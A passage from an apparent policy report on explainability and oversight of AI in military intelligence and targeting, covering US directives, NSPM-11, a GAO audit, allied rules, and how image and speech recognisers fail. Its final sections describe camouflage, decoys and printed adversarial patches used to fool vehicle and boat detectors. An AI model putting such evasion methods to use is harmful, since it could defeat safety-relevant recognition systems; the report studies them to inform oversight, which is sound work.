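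McMahon uses a surveillance report to show what a tool would need to do to meet the third standard. The watchers saw a driver run red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A tool that reports only that the subject drove "evasively" has replaced those facts with a judgement. It should give the facts first, then state the interpretation separately and cite a source for what counter-surveillance driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. By the same standard, the depot draft should describe the four vehicles as lorries that a model labelled as launchers. The draft also assumes, without saying so, that the fuel is for the missiles rather than the lorries.

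The fourth standard requires alternatives, and a language model can list several in seconds, such as an exercise, a routine move or a set of decoys. McMahon would also require the model to explain why each is less convincing than the main judgement, which takes evidence and a method for weighing hypotheses. Under the other standards, a model can write clearly, address a named reader's concerns, suggest a map and compare its draft with earlier reports if it has access to them. But readers need outcomes from many similar cases, not just one sentence, to tell whether its judgements are accurate.

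The image model alone meets almost none of the standards. It outputs a label, a score and a box on the image. These can be evidence under the first standard if the agency has recorded the model version, the date of the image and the error rate for this kind of terrain, but they don't support a claim about what the brigade intends.

With added sourcing, the assessment might read:

> A satellite image taken three days ago shows four lorries at the northern depot. An image model labelled all four as missile launchers, and an analyst confirmed two. In an intercepted call, an officer asked for fuel by Thursday; a linguist has checked the translation. We judge there is a roughly even chance that the brigade will launch missiles within 48 hours. This assumes that the fuel is for the missiles. An exercise would also fit the evidence. Our confidence is low because the image is old and we have only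 one call.

A language model could write this version too, if the file recorded what the analyst and the linguist did. The endnotes would still have to identify the image, the model and the call. The likelihood is two bands lower because the evidence, once set out, does not support the original claim.

Analysts could check every citation and still miss evidence that the tool left out. It might quote three documents correctly and omit a fourth that reports an annual exercise at the depot that week. The sixth standard requires analysts to acknowledge such contrary information, but they may never learn that it exists. They need to know what the tool searched and be able to run their own search. McMahon goes further and wants analysts to be able to explain how the tool reached its results. The case for this is strongest when they cannot repeat the search, because then they have no other way to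 find out what it missed.

### Directive 505 on artificial intelligence

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on 17 January as Directive 505, makes staff "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI. An analyst who signs the depot assessment is therefore accountable for any errors the model introduced.

Several other duties would help that analyst, or someone investigating afterwards:

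- Agencies must be able to audit their AI and must do so periodically, in a way that lets their staff verify the results.
- They must track the provenance of each AI system throughout its life and enter each model in a central registry.
- They must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.
- Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace what the AI recommends or finds.

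The notice to recipients partly solves McMahon's problem of analysts not knowing that software has already shaped their material. In the depot example, the analyst would learn from the notice that models produced the translation and labels, but not how often those models are wrong. The registry could show this, but the directive lets the intelligence community's chief AI officer decide what the entries contain. The directive itself does not require models to explain their output, although it requires agencies to follow the community's ethics guidance on AI.

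Many of the duties have exceptions. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Staff may reject outputs "when appropriate". Each agency audits its own systems. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else.

Two qualifiers matter most for analysis. AI systems must enable staff to follow Directives 203 and 206 only "when relevant". An agency could decide that this excludes transcription and object detection because they come before analysis, but an error there can enter the finished assessment as fact. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Some flexibility is reasonable because older systems may not record every step, but a single unrecorded step can prevent an analyst from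 tracing the word "launcher" back to the image. A deeper difficulty, according to Feldman, is that US surveillance rules assume information moves in separate units that people can tag, trace and delete. A model trained on thousands of reports does not preserve them as separate units, so an agency may be unable to say which reports influenced a given sentence.

### Risk rules that cite a rescinded memorandum

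Directive 505 also requires a common framework for managing risk. The framework must include at least the restrictions and safeguards in National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and in its companion document. Agencies may waive the minimum safeguards if they report the waiver within three days. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

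ODNI does not appear to have published a revision that deals with this. It has amended Directive 505 to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and related matters, but the amended text still relies on Memorandum 25. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an official list, includes Directive 505 and a notice that policies are under review, but ODNI has archived that website and no longer updates it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* gives only Directive 505's original date. Because that list omits the known amendment, it is weak evidence that nothing newer exists, and ODNI could have made changes without publishing them. In March 2026 the office was developing a new policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost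 spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

The duties on audits, provenance, the registry, notice and human responsibility do not depend on Memorandum 25, so its rescission leaves them in place. It is less clear whether the risk safeguards still apply. If the chief AI officer had already written them into a separate framework, they may continue to apply until someone changes that framework. If agencies were following them only through the reference to Memorandum 25, those agencies now have an instruction to comply with a rescinded document.

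Some requirements rest on statute, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. Congress.wiki's *50 USC 3334m*, an unofficial copy of the relevant section of the US Code, includes a duty to set standards for testing intelligence agencies' AI models in proportion to risk. The standards must cover performance, transparency and accountability in common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. Another copy, PolicyRisk's *Title 50*, includes minimum guidelines for evaluating models, such as continuous monitoring and conditions for retraining or retiring a model. Such tests could give the depot analyst the error rates missing from the image model's score, if the agency passes the results to the people who write the assessments.

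## What defence rules require, and whether they are followed

Analysts and commanders have separate rules for using AI. In the United States, the rules for commanders and their staff are mostly Pentagon and White House policies. Military staff must obey them, but the officials who issue a policy can rewrite it, and Congress has put only a few of the rules into law.

### The Pentagon's principles

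The secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), its directive on autonomous weapons, repeats them:

- *Responsible*: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
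- *Traceable*: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: the Pentagon can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

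The "traceable" principle concerns how a whole system is designed and documented, not whether someone can trace a particular output to its origins. A team could satisfy it with thorough records of the training data and good courses for operators, yet keep no log of what the software displayed on the day of a strike.

The wording also does not specify who has to understand the system, or how well. In the example of the lorry marked as a missile launcher, an engineer may know that the training set contained few water tankers. If the engineer counts as "relevant personnel", the Pentagon has arguably met the principle, even if the commander who approves the strike is never told about this gap in the training data.

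Unlike the Pentagon's more detailed rules, the principles apply to all of its AI, including the Maven Smart System.

### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own, so the rule cannot require a person to approve every target. People can also exercise judgement earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon.

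Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces use them in operations. Among other things, they check that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also check that trained operators can readily understand its controls, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences, such as those that protect a crewed ship from many incoming missiles at once. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

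The directive also contains the closest thing to an explainability requirement in these American rules. Designers must choose technology and data that are, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The personnel must be able to give the explanations, so the weapon need not produce them itself. The appropriate degree depends on the possible consequences of a mistaken attack or of outside interference with the weapon. The rules on controls are narrower. Operators must be able to see the system's status, distinguish their own actions from the weapon's, and turn functions on and off, but these rules don't require the system to show why it picked a particular vehicle.

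These requirements apply only to weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. On an ordinary reading, that last exclusion covers software that only recommends targets to a person.

The boundary between weapon systems and targeting software is not entirely clear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, alert operators to them or rank selected targets. Maven performs similar functions for many weapons but is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a revised directive should treat the chain of software leading to an attack as a weapon system.

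If Maven were a weapon system, it would still count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review as long as a person selected each target. But it would come under the directive's rules on testing, auditing and explainability. The retesting rule could matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that changes to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, require new tests. Replacing Claude with models from other companies would clearly call for such tests.

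### The January 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's programme for putting the 2020 principles into practice. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for it, and a 2022 plan divided these into 64 lines of work. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that redefined the term. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Responsible AI now means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it, and requires staff to measure how new AI affects the mission.

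The 2022 plan required the Pentagon to show that its systems deserved trust. The new wording mainly concerns which uses suppliers may forbid. A model with no usage policy would satisfy it even if nobody could explain the model's outputs.

The strategy did not abolish the older rules, although some critics thought it had. In March, Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which was still in place in June, when the president ordered it updated.

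Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how forces fight, and that troops can't depend on a tool its maker could withdraw. Anthropic's supporters answer that the law barely addresses some of these uses, so "lawful" permits too much. Other suppliers have compromised. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", but also states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons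 without appropriate human supervision. The same analysis notes that when a military has several suppliers, each has less power to enforce its terms. The dispute matters less for explainability than its prominence suggests, because Anthropic's limits restricted what the Pentagon could do with the model and did not require anyone to explain its outputs.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that replaced Biden's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and it covers decision support as well as weapons. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term:

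- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robustness* is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed.

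Explainability is not on the list, and the word appears nowhere in the memorandum. Controllability comes closest, because staff who monitor outcomes may notice that a model often mistakes water tankers for launchers. But that would take many cases and usually come after some of the strikes, so it would not help a commander who needs a reason to believe one label today. Reliability testing could supply part of that reason if the results reach the people who use the system. The memorandum requires standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days but does not mention giving commanders the results.

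Its section on accountability is also narrower than the title suggests. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for Americans' civil liberties and privacy. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. The clause adds little to the law of war and military law, under which a commander who approves a strike on a school abroad has to answer for it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon holds that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

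Like most presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 creates no right enforceable in court against the government. It does require agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on, or change it materially without federal knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the head of the agency grants an exception of up to a year. The approval requirement could help investigators, because it makes a supplier less likely to replace a model without leaving any trace.

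### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, though it cleared the 2023 version for public release.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building a headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems that would use such a directive every day. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and guidance for the rest of the armed forces was due on 4 December. Vincent mentions no new version of the directive, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules the command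 will work under.

### Speed and caution

In a January speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Hegseth complained that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles take months or years. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. NSPM-11 adds that competitors are already deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, delay leads to civilian deaths as well as lost military advantage. Another argument for speed is that companies now release new models every few months, so a two-year review may approve a model that has already been replaced twice.

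In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned, by contrast, that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval alone ensures control. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

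The two sides disagree less about speed than about which steps to cut. Few critics would object if the Pentagon cut a committee that duplicates another's work. But those who want to skip tests weaken their own best argument for the software, that it reduces civilian harm, because that claim depends on error rates that must be measured in realistic conditions. Shorter tests also leave commanders with less evidence about an opaque system, when test results may be the main justification for trusting it.

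Not all critics of the current rules want longer ones. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the directive's definitions need only an update, and that much of the public debate confuses them. CSIS supports annual revision but thinks it will matter only if the Pentagon changes its definition of an autonomous weapon.

### What the auditors found

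On 14 October 2026, the GAO published a review of how far the Pentagon follows its own Responsible AI guidance. Its auditors surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, including tools that recognise targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

NPR reports that most of the 10 teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks should find some.

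These numbers do not measure how common the problems are across the Pentagon. The auditors sampled less than 3% of the reported uses, and even if they had chosen these at random, four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not have planned its monitoring yet. Officials were describing their own work, so their answers are probably too favourable, if anything. The survey also did not test whether operators could explain an output or whether commanders had seen any error rates, so a project could comply fully with the tenets even if the reasons for a strike were poor.

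In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 posts for the division that oversees Responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The division belongs to the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Since August 2025 that office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, one level down. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that now supports Maven and may be the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer's office under a new name. If so, it is unclear what has happened to the three Responsible AI staff.

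The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage of staff and define roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where its officials discuss Responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that teams can fall short of the tenets without breaking a rule because the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

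### What Congress has made law

Some requirements would survive a change of policy. The defence authorisation act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards, and one creates a committee of senior officials to make policy on future AI. A further provision, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, appears to be part of the same act and requires the secretary to give notice of waivers. Notice makes it harder to use the urgent-need exception in secret, but it doesn't limit how often the Pentagon may use it.

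Drafts of the next act went further in the summer of 2026. The Senate version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer delete the phrase by revising a directive. The House version addresses decision support. It covers systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A separate proposal in the U.S. Senate (2026) would turn parts of the 2020 principles into statute and extend the review of autonomous weapons to supporting AI. Any of the three would bind the Pentagon only once enacted, and the House version would leave the Pentagon to write the guidelines.

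### Allied rules

Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so it avoids the gap between weapons and decision support in the American rules. Under its principle of understanding, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. Because the duty covers outputs, it is closer to the individual decision than the American principle is. Each major part of the ministry must also have a senior officer for responsible AI, which gives an investigator a named person to start with. The British principles don't require full transparency, which the 2022 policy that introduced them called neither desirable nor practicable.

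NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, one of which is "explainability and traceability". It commits them to AI applications that people can appropriately understand and review. The United States has therefore endorsed explainability in a NATO document but left it out of NSPM-11. Australia has had its own policy on military AI since March 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, the strictest general law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Once the act's rules for high-risk civilian systems take effect, a company that sells software to screen job applicants will have to provide logs and enough information for users to interpret the results. The act would not require this of the same company if it sold targeting software to a European army. The act still covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes, and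 it applies to an exempt system if someone later uses it for a civilian purpose such as policing.

| Rule | Covers decision support? | What people must be able to understand | Binding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Yes | The technology, its development and its operation | Pentagon staff, as policy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Only as part of a weapon system | Technologies and data sources; for operators, the system's status | Pentagon staff; officials can waive the senior review |
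| NSPM-11, 2026 | Yes | Not specified | US national security agencies, until a president changes it |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Yes | The system and its outputs | British defence staff, as policy |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | AI applications | Nobody in law; a political commitment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not if exclusively military | Outputs of high-risk civilian systems | Companies and public bodies, as law |

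### Talks between states

No treaty that specifically regulates autonomous weapons is in force. Government experts have discussed one in Geneva since 2017, under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Their current mandate is to draft elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. Their mandate doesn't cover software that leaves the decision to a person.

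The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in general, held in Geneva in June 2026. For these exchanges, Human Rights Watch prepared its call for explainability and traceability in all such systems, drawing partly on its research into Israel's digital tools in Gaza. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the exchanges were not negotiations. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the existing framework "contested and incomplete" and suggests design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life, alongside human control.

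The two largest military powers have made statements about human control but not about explanation. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and neither government has defined involvement, so it might include an officer approving a list of targets without seeing the evidence for any of them.

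## What image and speech recognition systems put out

A commander who approves a target, or an analyst who signs an assessment, often starts with a box on an image or a line of translated speech. Software produces these outputs in several steps, and each step discards information that people may need to check the result.

### From pixels to a labelled box

A digital image reaches a detector as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Detail much smaller than a pixel is lost. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses aerial photographs in which each pixel spans 12.5 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a car is about 36 pixels long, and a rifle is about eight pixels long and less than one wide. Software usually cuts a large image into tiles before the detector processes it, so the tile containing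 a lorry may not include the school gate next to it.

The network's layers then turn the numbers into features, which are patterns that helped tell objects apart during training. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a long cylinder. Some features may come from the background rather than the object.

The network uses the features to propose boxes and calculates a score for each label on its list. Many detectors then delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. This removes duplicates, but it can also remove the box around a second vehicle parked close to the first. The list of labels is usually fixed in advance. If it includes "missile launcher" but not "water tanker", the detector can only give a tanker the wrong label or miss it.

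Many displays show only the top label. The lorry in the earlier example might score 0.91 as a launcher and 0.07 as a tanker, while another lorry scores 0.51 and 0.48. If the screen shows "launcher" for both, the operator cannot tell that the second was nearly a tie.

The last step is to apply a threshold, the minimum score for displaying a box. Lowering it finds more real vehicles but causes more false alarms. An object that scores just below the threshold looks the same to the operator as empty ground. Fang and colleagues tried five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, and none was consistently best across their datasets. The right threshold also depends on the model. They treated a score of 0.7 as a confident detection for two of their detectors but required 0.95 for the other two. An instruction to act only on scores above 0.9 could therefore become stricter or looser after a software update.

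### From sound to a translated sentence

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. One part of the network, the encoder, turns these measurements into features. Another part, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, using the features and the words it has already written. The decoder is therefore partly a language model, and it can write a plausible sentence even when the sound gives it little information. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, blames this design for the sentences that Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, writes when nobody is speaking.

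A plain transcript leaves out tone, pauses and hesitation, and often who was speaking. It also gives only one wording. Suppose an officer on a bad line says either "fifteen" or "fifty", and the recogniser outputs "fifty". Software that translates the transcript has no access to the audio, so its translation will show no sign of the doubt. Translation can also add details that weren't in the original. Persian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the software has to select one in English, and an analyst looking for a particular man may take the "he" as evidence. Some systems translate directly from the audio, which leaves no transcript for a linguist to compare with the recording.

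In speaker matching, a network turns a voice into a list of numbers, and software measures how close that list is to one from a stored sample. The result is a similarity score, not the probability that the two voices belong to the same person. A different phone, a cold or a noisy room can change the score.

Most of the missing information exists when the software produces its output, so a system can pass it on:

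| Keep with the output | What it lets a user find out |
|---|---|
| Original image or audio clip | Whether a person sees or hears the same thing |
| Other labels or wordings, with their scores | Whether the choice was close |
| Threshold in use | How readily the system shows or hides an object |
| Time and place of the recording | Whether the object may have moved since |
| Sensor and viewing angle, or type of radio or phone line | Whether the system's test results apply |
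| Model version and list of possible labels | Which error rates apply, and whether the right answer was available |

### What a confidence score means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among detections with a score of about 0.9, about 90% should be correct. Testers check this by sorting detections with known answers into bands by score and comparing each band's mean score with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

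ECE = sum over bands of (share of cases in the band) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Score band | Detections | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.115, so the scores differ from the observed accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap is largest in the top band, which operators are most likely to trust. A launcher label that this detector scores at 0.91 falls in a band where one label in five is wrong.

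Engineers can often correct such scores by adjusting them to match results on a separate set of images. A low ECE can still hide serious errors. Suppose a detector gives every vehicle a score of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time in the desert and 70% of the time in towns. If half the test images come from each, the average accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, even though the score is too low in the desert and too high in towns. ECE also leaves out objects that the detector missed, because they have no score.

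### Sets of labels with a known error rate

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of one, and limits how often the set leaves out the correct label. Suppose a tester who will accept an error rate of 10% takes 99 images of known vehicles, notes the model's score for the correct label in each, and ranks these scores from highest to lowest. The 90th score becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.15, the software will output every label that scores at least 0.15 for a new vehicle. The lorry with scores of 0.91 and 0.07 gets only "launcher", while the lorry with 0.51 and 0.48 gets "launcher or tanker".

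The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the top 90 and meeting the cutoff. This holds for any network, even one with badly calibrated scores.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because new images are no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones. If the tester used summer images and the vehicles are now under snow, the correct labels will tend to score lower, and more than 10% may fall below the cut-off. The guarantee fails for the same reason if an enemy disguises the vehicles. The set also can't include a label that the model doesn't have. Even when conditions stay the same, the 10% is an average over all images, so the error rate could be 2% in open country and 30% in towns.

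### How rare targets produce false alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. In a hypothetical city where one building in 1,000 is military, a detector flags 95% of military buildings and 1% of civilian ones. Out of 100,000 buildings, 100 are military and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 civilian buildings. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged buildings, or about 8.7%, are military.

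The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all buildings that are military. If testers use equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, 99% of the flagged ones will be military. A score calibrated on that test would be far too high in the city, even if the detector recognised each kind of building as well there as in the test. On a known army base where half the buildings are military, the 99% figure would be about right. A commander therefore needs to know not only how accurate the software is, but also how large an area it searched and how common such targets are there.

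Voice searches have the same problem. If a system wrongly matches one voice in 100,000, a search through a million stored voices will return about ten false matches. Further evidence can raise the probability that a particular match is correct, but only if it isn't subject to the same errors as the first system.

### New terrain, angles and sensors

Public accuracy figures for military systems are scarce. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it was less accurate outside the desert settings that dominated its training data. Its models have changed since then. More recent public research uses smaller datasets and often civilian vehicles, so it is better evidence of how detectors fail than of how often fielded systems fail.

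A network may fail because it has learned the background instead of the object. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A standard network identified the right type in 90.8% of images. Shaya then trained and tested it on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, and it was still right in 63.3% of them, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Apparently, the ground around many of the vehicles was enough to identify their type.

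That shortcut fails in new places. When Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, it was right on 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes but only 22.8% of images from three others. Removing the background raised accuracy on the other three to 30.8%, so the ground had been misleading the network. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. On an older test of military vehicles, where networks now score about 99%, Shaya's network scored 73.3% from a thin frame of ground alone. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system recognises vehicles.

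The viewing angle also matters in radar images. A few strongly reflecting points produce much of a vehicle's radar image, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that a small change of angle can alter which points dominate. In Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Accuracy was lowest, at 9%, for a few vehicle types that had no training images at the test angle when most other types did. The network usually labelled them as one of those other types. A network may therefore label a new or rare vehicle as a common one.

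In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on photographs of replica landmines in Italy and tested them in the United States. All 35 lost accuracy. The best one in Italy found 85% of the mines there but only 40% in the United States. The detector least affected by the change fell from 81% to 68%. Another missed 64% of the mines in the American images, but 98% of its alarms were correct, so someone who checked only the places it flagged would have thought it excellent.

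The same study shows that tests can be wrong too. The names of the two mine types were swapped in an earlier version of the American data. Correcting this raised the measured accuracy of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points, although the detectors had not changed.

Image recognition systems often do worse in cities, where a wrong target is also most likely to harm civilians. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of vehicle detector on each of three sets of real aerial photographs and tested them on 5,453 artificial ones. All nine combinations did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did so in industrial scenes. Adding a few thousand real photographs of the scenes where they did poorly to the training data improved eight of the nine by up to 13 percentage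 points, though this gain was also measured on artificial images.

General-purpose models still need local tests. Some detectors accept any object name a user types in, so they need no training for a particular target. Fang and colleagues tried three of them on cars in aerial photographs of Utah. They scored between 9% and 18% on a common measure of detection accuracy, while ordinary detectors trained in New Zealand scored between 53% and 63%. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that such models did worst in crowded images with many similar types of vehicle. Panev and colleagues had two general vision-language models from 2025 draw boxes around vehicles, and people approved only 58.5% of the boxes. Newer models may do better, but a user can't assume this for a particular sensor.

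The effect of a new sensor on a model's performance depends on the task. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), moving a model to a different satellite's images made it much worse at finding clouds but slightly better at mapping floods. Testers therefore have to evaluate the model on each task that matters.

### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

An enemy will also try to cause errors, for example by camouflaging vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its score on a strict accuracy measure fell from 86.6 on ordinary vehicles to 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches caused more trouble than netting. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, and the detector mainly struggled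 to tell similar types apart. Adding training images with artificial camouflage raised the score to 69.9, which recovered less than half of the loss. An army with far more photographs might start with a better detector.

Both sides in Ukraine use cheaper tricks. Russia is buying inflatable jets and tanks from Chinese factories for a few hundred dollars, and a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*. A detector's score for labeling an inflatable tank "tank" may be high because the decoy does look like a tank. Good calibration on test images does not help if those images contained no decoys. Some Russian vehicles also carry bold striped patterns that may hide them from Ukrainian drones. Experts quoted in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expect any such pattern to work only briefly, presumably because the other side can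 add it to the training data.

Reifschneider (2026) found in *When appearance and motion disagree* that hiding an object and changing its label are different problems. The study tested printed patches designed to fool a harbour camera used to detect hostile drone boats. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. None of the 420 versions tested made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. Physical disguise could do that more easily, since a drone boat built into a fishing boat looks like a fishing boat.

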